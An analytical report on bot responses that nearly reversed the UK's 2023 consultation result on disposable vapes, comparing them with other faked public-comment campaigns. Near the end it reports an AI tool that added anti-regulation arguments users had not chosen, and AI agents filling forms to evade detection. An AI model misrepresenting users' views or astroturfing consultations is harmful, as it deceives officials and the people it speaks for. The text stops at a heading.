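| Individuals in Wales | 71% | 60.4% |
| Individuals in Scotland | 82.2% | 73.4% |
| Individuals in Northern Ireland | 90.4% | 84.9% |
| Organisations operating only in England | 92.2% | 61.6% |
| Organisations operating across the UK | 64% | 53% |
| Organisations operating across the UK and abroad | 61.3% | 32.3% |
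| Respondents who declared tobacco industry links | 64% | 54% |

Individuals in all four nations supported both proposals. Organisations were more divided about a ban. Among those that worked only in England, support for a ban was about 31 percentage points lower than support for restrictions, compared with about 10 points lower among individuals in England. Organisations that also operated abroad were the only group in the table without a majority for a ban, but their percentages are consistent with a group of only 31, of which 10 agreed.

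### How the majority would have reversed

Bot Mutiny reports Maani and Gilmore's calculation that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions if officials had counted every response as genuine. A simple check gives a slightly lower figure. If all 27,921 accepted respondents answered the question, the 18% who opposed restrictions were about 5,030 people. Adding the 90,835 automated responses makes roughly 95,860 opposing responses out of 118,756, or 80.7%.

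Counting "don't know" as disagreement gives 81.3%, and raises the genuine opponents to 20.4%, or about 5,700 people. Leaving out the people who skipped the question would also give 81.3% if about 26,800 of the accepted respondents answered it and about 1,100 did not.

The government's annex of results by location gives percentages but no counts, so it doesn't show which is right. The percentages do suggest that some respondents skipped questions. Among organisations operating across the UK, the percentages on a ban (53.0, 32.0 and 15.0) fit a group of 100, while those on the new age of sale for tobacco (71.4, 20.9 and 7.7) fit a group of 91. A few respondents in every hundred could easily have skipped the question on restrictions too.

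The second method is also closer to DHSC's, since the department based its percentages on those who answered each question, and it does not count undecided people as opponents. But the first needs only the published figures, so Maani and Gilmore may have used it. The choice makes little difference because apparent opposition rounds to 81% in every version.

### How good the detection had to be

If everyone answered the question, supporters of restrictions outnumbered opponents by about 17,200 among the accepted responses. The two sides would therefore have been level if about 17,200 automated responses, or 19% of those sent, had gone undetected. If only 26,800 people answered, the number needed would be about 4% lower.

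The table below shows what DHSC would have published if it had missed a given share of the automated responses, assuming they all opposed restrictions.

| Share of automated responses missed | Number missed | Apparent support | Apparent opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.6% | 18% |
| 1% | 908 | 77.1% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 4,542 | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| 10% | 9,084 | 60.1% | 38.1% |
| 19% | 17,259 | 49.2% | 49.3% |
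| 50% | 45,418 | 30.3% | 68.8% |
| All | 90,835 | 18.7% | 80.7% |

Officials had to catch just over four-fifths of the automated responses for the results to show more support than opposition for restrictions. They had to catch far more to publish an accurate percentage. A system that caught 95% would still have lowered the apparent support for restrictions by 11 percentage points, and readers of the report would have had no reason to doubt the result.

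In practice, officials were unlikely to catch only half of the automated responses. Almost all of them followed one pattern, so a rule that caught one would catch nearly all the others, and without such a rule officials might have missed them all. The sender made them easier to detect by sending about five times the 17,200 needed to reverse the result. Spread over the eight weeks, 17,200 responses would have arrived at a much less conspicuous rate of one every 4.7 minutes. The sender could not have known the number needed in advance, because it depended on how many real people would respond and what they would say.

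Even without a system for detecting bots, someone would probably have noticed a problem when compiling the results. The question on restrictions would have had well over 100,000 answers, while the questions the bots skipped could have had at most 27,921 each. Officials would have had to explain why 90,000 respondents answered about disposable vapes but not about flavours, packaging or cigarettes.

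### The separate question about a ban

The University of Bath's account implies that almost all the automated responses addressed only the question on restrictions. If so, the 69% in favour of a ban would have stood even if DHSC had removed no responses.

The department would then have had two contradictory results, with 81% of respondents against any restrictions and 69% in favour of the strictest kind. Opponents of the ban could have argued that the first result made the second irrelevant, since there is no need to choose a form of restriction if people don't want one. But such a large contradiction would have given officials another reason to look at the data.

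If the bots answered both questions and opposed both proposals, an unfiltered count would have shown about 83% against a ban and 16% in favour. The filtered count's majority for a ban was also easier to overturn, as around 12,000 undetected automated responses, or 13% of those sent, would have been enough.

### Would ministers have changed their minds?

The government would have lost one of its arguments if the percentage had been reversed. In its response, it introduced its decision by citing "widespread support for prohibiting the sale and supply of disposable vapes", which it could not have done above a table showing 81% opposition to any restrictions. It also called the case for action "finely balanced", and a minister may well be more reluctant to make a close decision against apparent public opposition.

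However, the decision depended on weighing the interests of adult smokers against those of children, and the reasons that settled it (waste, price and convenience) do not depend on how many people agree with them. The automated responses contained no comments, so they included no arguments against those reasons.

Even if the automated responses had not been filtered out, officials would still have had the comments from real respondents. Both supporters and opponents of restrictions commonly raised concerns about the environmental impact of disposables or about recycling, and many supporters asked for a complete ban. The percentages in an unfiltered report would therefore have shown overwhelming opposition that the text did not reflect.

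The government's other decisions are better evidence of how much the percentages mattered. On vape flavours, 47% of respondents agreed with restrictions and 51% disagreed. The government nevertheless announced that it would take powers to restrict flavours, generously describing the feedback as showing "support for policies to regulate vape flavours".

A narrow majority of respondents (50.4%) also said that higher prices would not reduce vaping among young people, while 42.2% said they would. The government still saw "a strong case" for making vapes less affordable. It pointed out that more than 70% of respondents aged 13 to 17 expected higher prices to work, although it had heard from only 248 people in that age group. For shops that sold tobacco to under-age customers, 44% of respondents chose a fine of £200 and 17.8% chose £100. The government chose £100, to match the penalties for similar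 offences.

These examples differ somewhat from the case of disposables. The majority against flavour restrictions was only 51%, which is easier to ignore than 81%. The government was also only taking powers, and it promised to consult again before using them.

Wales provides a closer comparison. Of the individual respondents there, 67.6% opposed restrictions on flavours and 30.1% supported them. The Welsh Government (2024) still announced, on the day the results came out, that it would support the UK legislation to restrict vapes, which was to include the powers over flavours. However, only about 1,000 people in Wales had responded, and the Welsh ministers may have looked mainly at the UK total.

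Ministers had other evidence of public opinion. In a YouGov and ASH poll cited by the government, 75% of adults in Great Britain supported a ban on sweet names, cartoons and bright colours on vape packaging, and 74% supported limits on promotion in shops. The quoted results did not cover disposables, but a consultation in which four-fifths of people rejected any restrictions on the type of vape most popular with children would have seemed odd compared with them. France, Germany and Belgium had committed to banning disposables, and the government worried that the UK might become "an international outlier" if it did not keep pace on youth vaping.

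The automated responses could more plausibly have delayed or weakened the policy than stopped it. Ministers could have compromised by allowing only specialist shops to sell disposables, which respondents on both sides had suggested. They could also have ordered more research, or given businesses much longer than the six-month minimum to adapt. Opponents would have quoted the 81% in Parliament and perhaps in court, where they could have argued that ministers had not conscientiously considered the responses. Ministers are free to disagree with a majority, but they would have needed to explain why.

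A delay might have left the decision to the Labour government that took office in July 2024. That government kept the ban and introduced a stronger tobacco bill than its predecessor's, so it seems unlikely that it would have dropped the policy because of an old consultation. The sender's best hope was probably a weaker measure or a few more months of sales.

### The law that banned disposable vapes

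The ban on disposable vapes came from environmental regulations that were in force well before the Tobacco and Vapes Act became law. Some newspapers wrongly reported that the ban was part of the Act.

The split goes back to the consultation. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make their own environmental policy, and DHSC said at the time that it would work with the environment department and the devolved administrations to agree an approach to disposables. When the results came out in January 2024, the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments announced they would legislate for a ban. Officials in Northern Ireland, which was only just regaining a working government, said they would consider legislation later.

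Governments could ban disposable vapes through regulations, without a new Act of Parliament. Ministers make regulations under powers in an existing Act, and lawmakers can usually accept or reject them but not amend them. England's are the Environmental Protection (Single-use Vapes) (England) Regulations 2024. The Scottish Government held a further consultation on a draft of its regulations from 23 February to 8 March 2024, according to Tobacco Tactics. Even if the automated responses had gone undetected in 2023, Scottish ministers would have received another set of responses before their ban became law.

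The ban took effect on 1 June 2025 (Tobacco Tactics, *New TCRG Research on Industry Response to Ban on Single-Use E-cigarettes*). That was 16 months after the announcement, far longer than the six months' notice the government had promised businesses. The ban covers vapes with and without nicotine because both create the same waste.

The Tobacco and Vapes Act took longer to pass. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government introduced the first version of the bill, which fell when he called the 2024 general election. Labour introduced a new version in November 2024, which Tobacco Tactics' *New TCRG research* (2025) calls more ambitious, and MPs were still debating it the following March. It received Royal Assent and became an Act on 29 April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Selling disposable vapes had by then been illegal for almost 11 months.

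In the 2023 consultation, 63.2% of respondents supported the new age of sale for tobacco, the Act's best-known measure, and 32.2% opposed it. The automated responses could not have changed those figures.

The Act also gives ministers powers to regulate the flavours, packaging and display of vapes, but they must still write the detailed rules. In July 2026 the four governments opened a consultation on some of them. The UK government's *Tobacco and vapes* (2026) covers packaging, appearance and display. A vaping company that wants to influence those rules therefore has more at stake in this consultation than in the equivalent questions in 2023, when ministers were deciding only whether to take the powers.

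Evidence about the effects of the ban on disposables is still early. *Impact of the disposable vape ban in Great Britain*, a 2026 preprint, uses monthly surveys of 118,946 people aged 16 and over to look for changes in vaping and smoking after the ban was announced and after it began. Its data end in February 2026, less than nine months after shops had to stop selling disposables. That is a short time to judge whether people who used them to give up cigarettes have gone back to smoking.

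## Who sent them?

Nobody has publicly identified the sender, and no published evidence ties the responses to any particular company, group or person. Bot Mutiny reports that Maani and Gilmore wrote that they could not "attribute source, intent or commercial sponsorship" from what DHSC had released to them. Someone who made or sold disposable vapes had the clearest motive for a campaign this narrow, but one vaper with basic programming skills could have sent every response.

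### Signs of an organised campaign

Maani and Gilmore did not name a culprit, but they wrote that the number of automated responses and their shared direction "suggest a coordinated campaign". They indicated their suspicions by comparing it with the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to manipulate consultations. Maani told Bowthorpe that doctors should be aware of the "sheer scale and coordination" of the opposition to restrictions on vaping. Caroline Cerny, the deputy chief executive of ASH, also raised commercial interests when she reacted to the study.

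"Coordinated" is a questionable word here because it implies that somebody organised a group of people. That is probably true when 90,000 people send a department the same opinion in the same form, but one program could send 90,000 identical responses without a group being involved.

The number of responses is also weak evidence of money or staff. An organisation that wants 90,000 real people to respond has to find and persuade them, which usually means paying for advertising, leaflets or a large mailing list. Someone with a working script can go from 900 responses to 90,000 by changing one number and leaving the computer on for another day. Renting a small server costs a few pounds a month. DHSC traced the responses to a small number of IP addresses, which either one person or a company could easily have obtained.

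The poorly disguised automation is slight evidence against a well-funded operation, since a competent contractor would have hidden it better. However, a client who buys this kind of service may be unable to judge its quality, and has little official recourse if the work is poor.

### The plain packaging consultation

Maani and Gilmore cited the 2012 consultation on plain packaging, a proposal to remove branding from cigarette packs, as an example of the industry's record. Of the 668,433 responses, 665,989 were campaign responses, sent by real people using wording or a form supplied by an organisation. Most of these were postcards, emails, letters or petitions, according to the UK government's *Standardised packaging of tobacco products*, and officials counted everyone who signed a petition as a separate respondent. Only 2,444 responses answered several or all of the questions.

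The tobacco industry campaigned heavily against plain packaging. Japan Tobacco International (JTI) launched a £2 million campaign, according to Cancer Research UK's *Plain packs thanks for your support* (2012). Imperial Tobacco promoted an advert through leaflets that said "Say NO to plain packs", and Tobacco Tactics' *Plain Packaging Opposition in the UK* notes that the leaflets did not openly identify the company. This is a fairly mild precedent for concealment.

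But the 665,989 responses did not all come from the industry's side. In a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2013), the government described strong views on both sides and "a range of organisations generating campaigns and petitions". Cancer Research UK had mobilised its supporters. Of the people who gave detailed feedback, 53% favoured plain packaging. JTI (2014) complained that most of the published responses in favour also seemed to follow templates. The total therefore shows how common organised responses were, but it does not measure the industry's activity.

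A second consultation, in 2014, shows more clearly that opponents could recruit respondents. The trade magazine Convenience Store reported that 123,269 of the 137,711 responses came through Forest, a smokers' rights group with tobacco industry links that ran the Hands Off Our Packs campaign. Another 10,001 came from a postcard campaign by the Tobacco Retailers Alliance.

More recently, *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reported on a study of responses to the Australian government's proposed vaping reforms. The study found that 26% of the responses from individual e-cigarette users contained template text that the tobacco and vaping industry had supplied as part of an astroturfing campaign. Astroturfing means making an organised or paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Working through individuals also let the industry avoid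 declaring a conflict of interest. The article appeared two months before the UK consultation opened.

The bots' operator invented respondents, whereas a person who signs a prepared campaign postcard exists and has agreed to send it. That person may know little about the subject, but a department can reasonably count them as one person with one opinion. The earlier campaigns show that tobacco companies and their allies wanted to influence consultations through large numbers of responses, and sometimes hid their role, but not that any of them had used a program to make people up.

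Organisations that can recruit real supporters also have less need to invent them. Forest's 123,269 responses in 2014 outnumbered the automated responses in 2023, and DHSC could not have rejected them as fraudulent.

### What the tobacco companies wanted

Among people who declared tobacco links, 64% supported restrictions on disposable vapes and 54% supported a ban, which seems at first to suggest that the industry did not send the automated responses. Some of them suggested banning disposables instead of regulating vape packaging, according to the UK government.

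However, this group is a poor guide to what tobacco companies thought. Respondents decided for themselves whether they had a link, the question covered indirect links, and the group included individuals. A shop assistant who declared a link because the shop sold cigarettes would have counted as much as a multinational. Only 56% of the group opposed the change to the age of sale for tobacco, whereas all four of the multinational tobacco companies did.

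The companies' own statements are better evidence, and they suggest the opposite. JTI told DHSC that it disagreed with restrictions on the sale and supply of disposables, the subject of the question the bots answered. British American Tobacco (BAT) published a briefing against a ban. Tobacco Tactics also records organisations' positions in the Scottish Government's 2024 consultation on how to implement its own ban. Four of the 45 respondents declared tobacco links. BAT, Imperial Brands and the Scottish Grocers' Federation opposed the ban, while the Association of Convenience Stores asked for more time to phase it in.

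Britta Matthes and her colleagues examined the companies' arguments more closely in *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*. The 43 documents they studied came from 33 companies and other organisations, including the four multinationals and ten bodies with current links to them. The paper is about the measures in the bill, so it has little on the ban on disposables. On other vaping rules, the multinationals and their allies argued that limits on flavours and packaging would increase smoking and illegal sales, and that the government should enforce existing law instead. Several manufacturers said they were committed to dealing with the environmental impact of disposables. In *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation*, Hamilton, Ponsford and Hartwell (2024) likewise found familiar industry arguments in responses to an earlier Scottish proposal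 on vape advertising.

So the big tobacco companies had a motive, but they had a much stronger one to oppose the new age of sale, which would gradually end legal cigarette sales. Philip Morris's UK subsidiary told DHSC that the consultation was unlawful and called, unsuccessfully, for a judicial review. A tobacco company that was already running a bot could have added an answer on the age of sale with almost no extra effort, yet nearly all the automated responses left that question blank. This is the best available evidence that the sender wasn't a tobacco company. It isn't conclusive, because ministers had already announced the policy, and a company might have avoided the question to hide its involvement.

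By contrast, Matthes and colleagues found that vaping and nicotine companies without current ties to the multinationals either supported the new age of sale or did not mention it. The bots did not mention it either, which fits these companies' position better than the multinationals'.

The same study suggests why a tobacco company might have acted covertly. The multinationals had not run an extensive media campaign like the one against plain packaging, perhaps because it would have contradicted their claims to be moving away from cigarettes. A company in that position might have preferred to oppose the proposals anonymously. But the companies would also have been quiet if they had simply decided against a mass campaign.

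### Makers and sellers of disposable vapes

Manufacturers, importers, wholesalers and shops all stood to lose money from a ban on disposable vapes. The UK Vaping Industry Association opposed the proposals. On the day the consultation closed, it publicised research that it said showed adult vapers relied on flavours and disposables.

The bots ignored flavours and answered only on disposables, which is a better clue to who sent them than their number. Most people who objected to the vaping proposals cared more about flavours. Among the accepted responses, 51% opposed restrictions on flavours but only 18% opposed restrictions on disposables. In *The Vaping 2023 Consultation*, an appeal to customers of the online retailer Vape Club, Paine (2023) called flavours "perhaps the most important point". The petition that the director of the vape retailer VPZ started about the later bill was also about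 flavours. Whoever sent the bots may therefore have had a particular interest in selling disposables.

The narrow focus on disposables makes a seller more likely than a tobacco company or a general vaping campaign, but it is not enough to identify one. Sellers of disposables also had good reason to oppose flavour restrictions, because disposables come in many flavours. The sender may have picked disposables because they were in the news, or because the government had not yet decided what to do about them.

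The boundary between the tobacco and vaping industries is also unclear. The UK Vaping Industry Association announced only in September 2023, a month before the consultation, that it had ended its relationship with the four big tobacco companies. VPZ, which had received a loan from Philip Morris's UK subsidiary, remained a member. Matthes and colleagues also found that a harm reduction group had denied any tobacco links in its consultation response, although it had received money directly from a tobacco company. The same sender could therefore be both a vaping group and a tobacco-funded group.

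### Campaigners and their supporters

Vape retailers openly asked their customers to respond. Paine's appeal, published on 31 October 2023, told vapers that the consultation was their "only chance to speak up" and asked them to recruit friends and family. He offered help with the form and invited customers to tell the company when they had responded so that it could keep a rough tally. This was ordinary campaigning, like a health charity's emails to its supporters. The consumer group New Nicotine Alliance publicly criticised the ban when ministers announced it, Asian Trader reported.

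An appeal like this would not by itself leave the traces DHSC found. Customers who followed Paine's link would have gone through the form in order, on their own phones and computers. They would have answered different sets of questions, and some would have written about giving up smoking.

Open campaigns also tend to attract fewer people. *Flavour petition hits 12,000* (2025) reports that VPZ's petition had just over 12,000 signatures when the government responded. The bots sent more than seven times as many responses to a form that took longer to complete.

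Someone who saw an appeal could still have decided to go further. A vaper who had given up smoking with disposables, and had read that the government was about to take them away, might have felt justified in answering more than once. If they could program, they could have sent 90,835 responses with little extra effort. They might not have considered whether the result was believable, which would explain why the responses were so crude. A lone vaper is about as plausible as a commercial sender, and would have needed no help from a campaign group.

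### Could it have been a trick?

Someone who supported the ban could have sent the responses to make its opponents look dishonest. The campaign was conspicuous, and in 2026 it embarrassed opponents of restrictions, although no one had shown that any of them were involved.

But a person planning this would have needed DHSC to discover the bots and publicise them. If officials had missed them, the trick would have damaged the policy that the sender supported. The department mentioned the bots only briefly, in January 2024, without revealing which side they had taken, and the sender apparently did nothing to draw attention to that. The responses also contained no slogan or company name pointing to a particular opponent. Carelessness is a simpler explanation for the crude responses.

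### Was it a crime?

DHSC used the word "fraudulent" for responses it had decided to exclude, but it had not established that anyone committed a crime. It did not mention the police in its published explanation of how it identified the bots, though it may have referred the matter to them without announcing it. The department later withheld records under a law enforcement exemption, but this doesn't show whether it made a referral, because the exemption also covers preventing future crime.

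The Computer Misuse Act 1990 might apply. Under section 3, you commit an offence if you do something to a computer that you know you have no authority to do, and you intend to impair its operation or the reliability of its data, or are reckless about whether you will. Prosecutors could argue that 90,835 invented respondents made the consultation data unreliable. The sender could reply that the form was open to the public and that the computer accurately recorded everything it received.

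The High Court considered a related argument in 2006, in *DPP v Lennon*. A teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer, and argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving emails. The court decided that this consent did not cover a flood of messages intended to disrupt the system. Consent to receive responses through a consultation form presumably has similar limits, although there is no public evidence that the bots disrupted the website.

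The Fraud Act 2006 fits less well. Section 2 covers dishonest false representations, including those made to a machine, but the person must intend to gain money or property or cause someone else to lose it. A vaper who wanted to keep buying disposables probably had no such intention. A company protecting its sales might have, but prosecutors would have to address how any gain depended on what ministers decided months later.

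The sender's identity therefore affects the legal position as well as the politics. Whether the sender used real people's names or email addresses would also matter, but DHSC has not disclosed this.

### What could identify the sender

The IP addresses would be the obvious place to start. An internet provider may be able to match an address and a time to a customer, and a company that rents out servers may have a name and payment details. Investigators would need legal authority to obtain these records and would need to act quickly, because providers do not keep them indefinitely. If a sender used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a customer's own address, DHSC's logs might show only the VPN company's address.

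The operator's first visits to the form could be more useful for identifying them than the automated responses that followed. Before writing the script, the operator probably opened the form in an ordinary browser to see how it worked, perhaps from home or an office and without hiding their IP address. They may also have submitted a genuine response, which could still be among the 27,921 that DHSC accepted. An investigator could look for an early visit with the same browser details, or the same three answers, as the automated responses. The investigator could also check whether the two automated responses that did not follow the usual pattern were tests.

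Identifying the connection's owner would not necessarily reveal who was responsible. If the owner worked for a vape importer, for example, investigators would still have to find out whether that person had acted alone. Emails, invoices or a contractor's account could show who had ordered and paid for the work. Such evidence can last much longer than a server log. Much of what researchers know about tobacco companies' past lobbying comes from internal documents that the companies had to release in American lawsuits.

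Nobody appears to have claimed responsibility. Bot Mutiny collected public reactions from DHSC, ASH and Demos, but none from a tobacco or vaping company. DHSC promised to delete the IP addresses. If it has, identifying the sender probably now depends on somebody who was involved, or knew about it, coming forward.

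## Was this the first case of its kind?

The UK case was probably not the first. In June 2018, a bot reportedly sent 255,000 comments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about flavours in vapes and other tobacco products. But the details of that case come almost entirely from one news outlet, and the UK case is much better documented. It may be the first in which a government department itself counted the automated responses to a health consultation and later released their contents.

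### What the researchers claimed

According to Bot Mutiny, Maani and Gilmore wrote that the episode "appears to be the first documented instance of large-scale automated interference" with a formal consultation on public health policy. The University of Bath publicized the study less cautiously, calling it "the first peer-reviewed evidence" of such interference in one paragraph and "the first documented evidence" in a list of key points. Sarwar quotes the researchers as writing "This is the first documented instance", without "appears to be".

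The claim about peer review is true as long as no earlier journal article described a similar case. The claim about documentation is stronger, because any reliable record of an earlier case, including an official statement or a news report, would make it false. Neither claim covers bots on social media or consultations on subjects other than public health.

### The FDA's 2018 call for comments

In March 2018 the FDA asked the public about the role of flavours in tobacco products, a category that in US law includes most vapes. It used an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which a US agency can issue before drafting a rule. The closest British equivalent is a call for evidence. The FDA had not proposed a ban on vape flavours, but one could have followed.

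Tobacco Reporter's *Spam flavor* summarises Brent Stafford's original July 2018 story on Regulator Watch, a site that follows vaping regulation in the US and Canada. FDA sources told Stafford that someone had entered more than 255,000 fake comments, which they called "unprecedented". The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* reports that the comments arrived between 8 and 11 June and that technical staff traced them to four IP addresses. A bot running for all four days would have sent about 44 comments a minute.

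The comments were unsigned, and each followed one of four templates. Three borrowed language from a letter that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American anti-smoking group, had sent to the head of the FDA that April. The fourth came from a form letter to mayors by California's public health department. All four criticised flavours, so this bot took the opposite side from the one in the UK. The borrowed wording does not implicate either organisation, because anyone who had seen the letters could have copied them.

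The flood of comments reportedly almost crashed the government's servers. FDA staff also had to read and approve each comment before it could appear online, and by 9 July more than 517,000 were waiting for approval, according to Tobacco Reporter. Vaping groups had been urging their supporters to comment, and they feared the confusion would put people off commenting.

A larger figure followed in August. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Flavored comments*, Stafford reported that staff at Regulations.gov, the website where US agencies collect comments, had found that 95% of the 525,000 comments came from bots or were duplicates. McDonald (2018) wrote in *FDA Found 502,000 Spam Flavor Comments* that about 22,000 legitimate comments were left for the FDA to analyse. He thought the "bizarre, amateurish" attack had helped neither side and might have been a vandal's work.

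### How firm is the evidence?

Several outlets carried the story, but all took their main figures from Regulator Watch, which relied on unnamed officials. Some also had a point of view. McDonald, for example, disclosed that he was on the board of an American vaping consumers' group, and vapers had reason to welcome the news that hundreds of thousands of comments against flavours were fake.

An FDA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the agency knew about automatically generated comments, but did not say how many there were. Press officer Michael Felberbaum added that the comment process "is not a vote" and that the FDA bases its decisions on reasoning and scientific evidence.

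In May 2022, the FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It wrote there that it had received over 525,000 comments on flavours in 2018 and that a large proportion were form letters from 61 organised campaigns. The passage confirms the total and the heavy duplication, but it does not confirm the 255,000 comments or the four addresses, and it does not mention bots. The omission is only weak evidence against the bot story, since the FDA was summarising arguments about menthol and had little reason to discuss an old technical problem.

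The 95% figure is a poor measure of automation because it includes ordinary duplicates. When the FDA asked about menthol in 2013, some 165,000 of the roughly 174,000 comments came through 41 organised campaigns. That is also 95%, and the FDA did not attribute any of it to bots. In 2018, if four addresses sent 255,000 comments, roughly 245,000 others were automated or duplicated, and the 61 campaigns could account for all of those others. The reported bot would then have sent just under half of the total, compared with 76% in the UK, although it sent almost three times as many comments.

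A bot is a better explanation for these comments than a campaign website sending them for real supporters. Such a site would normally include the supporters' names, and these comments had none. The FDA also referred to automatically generated comments. Even the four addresses don't prove that a bot was responsible, though, because a campaign website could have used them too.

The FDA therefore almost certainly received automated comments in 2018, and probably a great many, though the exact number is uncertain. This case counts against the "first" claim unless "documented" means that the agency published a count, or a call for information before a rule exists is not a consultation. Most readers would not understand the claim in either of those ways. The FDA's call was a formal step towards possible regulation and was open to anyone.

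A smaller case also came before the UK one. In 2019, Max Weiss submitted machine-written comments to a federal consultation on health coverage in Idaho (Nextgov, *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs*, 2019). He did this as an experiment, not to change the policy.

### The net neutrality comments

The largest known case of fake comments was outside health policy. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all online traffic alike. In May 2021, after an investigation of about four years, New York Attorney General Letitia James reported that nearly 18 million were fake.

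The fake comments came from both sides. A campaign funded by large broadband companies produced about 8.5 million that supported repeal, and the companies spent $4.2 million generating and submitting comments. The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketing. They were supposed to offer small rewards, such as gift cards, to people who agreed to put their names to a comment. Nearly all of these firms instead faked the consent and submitted comments in the names of real people without their knowledge.

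Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality and used invented names and addresses. A 19-year-old college student sent more than 7.7 million of these with automated software. The investigators could not identify who sent the other 1.6 million.

Three of the lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay a total of $4.4 million, and three more agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000. The broadband companies paid no penalty. The Attorney General criticised them for ignoring warning signs but did not find that they had known about the fraud. The FCC had voted in December 2017 to repeal the rules, long before anyone had worked out where the comments came from.

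One student sent about 85 times as many comments as the UK bot sent responses, so the UK responses need not have come from a large organisation. The case of the lead generators shows that a company may pay for real supporters and receive invented ones. Something similar could have happened in the UK if a vape seller had hired a contractor to recruit respondents through social media, the source given in almost all the automated responses. There is no evidence that this happened, but a commercial sponsor would not necessarily have known about the bots.

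New York's investigators succeeded where Maani and Gilmore could not, because the investigators had legal powers to demand records from the companies involved. They also had names, addresses and text to follow up, none of which appeared in the answers that DHSC released.

### Real people with supplied words in Australia

Many organised campaigns don't need to invent respondents. For the Australian study mentioned earlier, Michelle Jongenelis of the University of Melbourne and her colleagues examined about 2,400 responses to a consultation by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines regulator, on proposed vaping reforms. They set aside the responses from organisations, which left 1,405 from people who said that they used e-cigarettes. Jongenelis read them all and found that 370, or 26%, included text from a template supplied by a vaping industry body, Davey reports.

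This method can find copied sentences, but it misses people who rewrote an argument from the template, so the campaign's influence may have been greater than 26%. But some of the 370 people probably agreed with everything they copied and would have opposed the reforms anyway. Many vapers clearly had reasons of their own, since 24% of all the vapers said the reforms infringed their freedom and 55% mentioned benefits such as easier breathing.

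The researchers objected mainly that the template let the industry avoid declaring its interest. The vapers who used it might not have known who had paid for the arguments.

### The comments on the US menthol ban

The FDA's 2022 proposals would have banned menthol cigarettes and flavoured cigars. The FDA extended the comment period from 60 to 90 days and received about 175,000 comments on menthol and 71,000 on cigars. Researchers at Rutgers University later examined all 246,808 comments.

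According to Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban*, researchers downloaded the comments on the ban and used statistical software to find recurring phrases, which they used to match the comments to 17 form letters. They then removed the form letters and near-duplicates and read the rest. The study appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026.

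| | Menthol cigarettes | Flavoured cigars |
|---|---|---|
| Form letters, as a share of comments | 97% | 93% |
| Unique comments | 3,342 | 1,432 |
| Share of unique comments opposed to the ban | 96% | 99% |

About 46% of the menthol form letters, or roughly 78,000, contained material that the researchers could trace to tobacco companies, including campaigns by Reynolds American and Altria. According to an earlier study in the same project, companies emailed their customers and directed them to a website to pick from prewritten arguments. The site then assembled a letter and sent it to the FDA.

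The lead author, Andrea Villanti, argues that President Joe Biden's administration used the number of comments as a reason to delay the ban, without considering how few people had written their own or how far tobacco companies had shaped the rest. The administration postponed its decision in April 2024, and the rules were withdrawn in January 2025, after Donald Trump took office.

There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. When the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, announced the delay to the tobacco policy, he cited the volume of comments, saying that the comment period had produced "an immense amount of feedback" and that more conversations were needed.

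It is less clear that the volume of comments caused the delay. The FDA had already worked through them and sent its final rules to the White House in 2023. Becerra also mentioned feedback from the civil rights and criminal justice movements, some of whose members feared that a ban would lead to more policing of Black communities. But the leading arguments in the unique comments were about lost sales, illegal trade and the merits of education over prohibition. The policing argument was more prominent in news coverage, so it may have reached the White House mostly through routes other than the comments. The delay also came roughly six months before a presidential election.

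Filtering out every form letter would not have changed the apparent balance of opinion either, because almost all the unique comments opposed the bans. In the UK, however, filtering reversed the result.

### What each campaign faked

A campaign can fake who is responding, how many people are responding, or whose words they are using. The cases differ in which of these they involved:

| Case | Senders | Number of people | Wording |
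|---|---|---|---|
| UK vaping consultation, 2023 | Apparently invented | Faked | None |
| FDA call on flavours, 2018, as reported | Unnamed | Faked | Copied from health organisations |
| Net neutrality, broadband campaign, 2017 | Real people, without their consent | Faked | Supplied by the campaign |
| Net neutrality, student, 2017 | Invented | Faked | Supplied by the student |
| Australian vaping reforms | Real, as far as is known | Genuine, as far as is known | Partly from a template |
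| US menthol ban, 2022 | Real, as far as is known | Genuine, as far as is known | Mostly form letters |

The plain packaging campaigns of 2012 belong with the last two. Critics often call all these cases manipulation. But officials can reasonably discard responses from invented people and still count real people who send form letters, even if 10,000 copies of a letter contain no more evidence than one.

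AI makes the division less clear. In the disputed EU tobacco consultation described earlier, Philip Morris reportedly offered people an AI tool that wrote their responses for them. Only one of the 11 points users could choose from supported stricter rules, according to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, an article by the anti-smoking campaign Génération Sans Tabac. In at least 50 cases, the tool reportedly added arguments against regulation that the user had not selected. Philip Morris denies rigging the consultation. If the report is accurate, real people agreed to respond, but some of the opinions sent in their names were not theirs.

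The UK sender faked less than most in similar cases, submitting no written text and, as far as anyone knows, impersonating nobody. Ticking boxes was enough to change DHSC's percentages. The FDA, by contrast, asked for written comments, and its 2022 summary described the arguments on each side without giving percentages for and against. Although 255,000 copies of four letters could clog the FDA's system, they could not reverse a published result.

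DHSC counted the automated responses, published the number within two months of the consultation closing, and later released the answers, so outsiders could work out how the bots would have affected the result. No earlier health consultation appears to have offered all of this. The University of Bath's claim to the first peer-reviewed evidence may well be right too.

It may also be the first known case in a UK government consultation, although automated campaigns had reached Parliament before. In 2016 the House of Commons Petitions Committee removed about 77,000 fraudulent signatures from a petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. Other departments may also have counted bots as members of the public without finding out. Ireland's health department, for example, could not have recognised a similar set of automated responses in the same winter as the UK consultation,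 because it collected no IP addresses.

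## Would officials catch such a campaign today?

Officials would almost certainly catch an exact repeat of the 2023 campaign, but they could easily miss a smaller, more careful one. A sender in 2026 can use an AI system that fills in a form page by page and writes a different comment each time. Software that detects AI-written text would help only a little, because it makes mistakes and many real people now write with AI.

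### Which of the 2023 signs would remain

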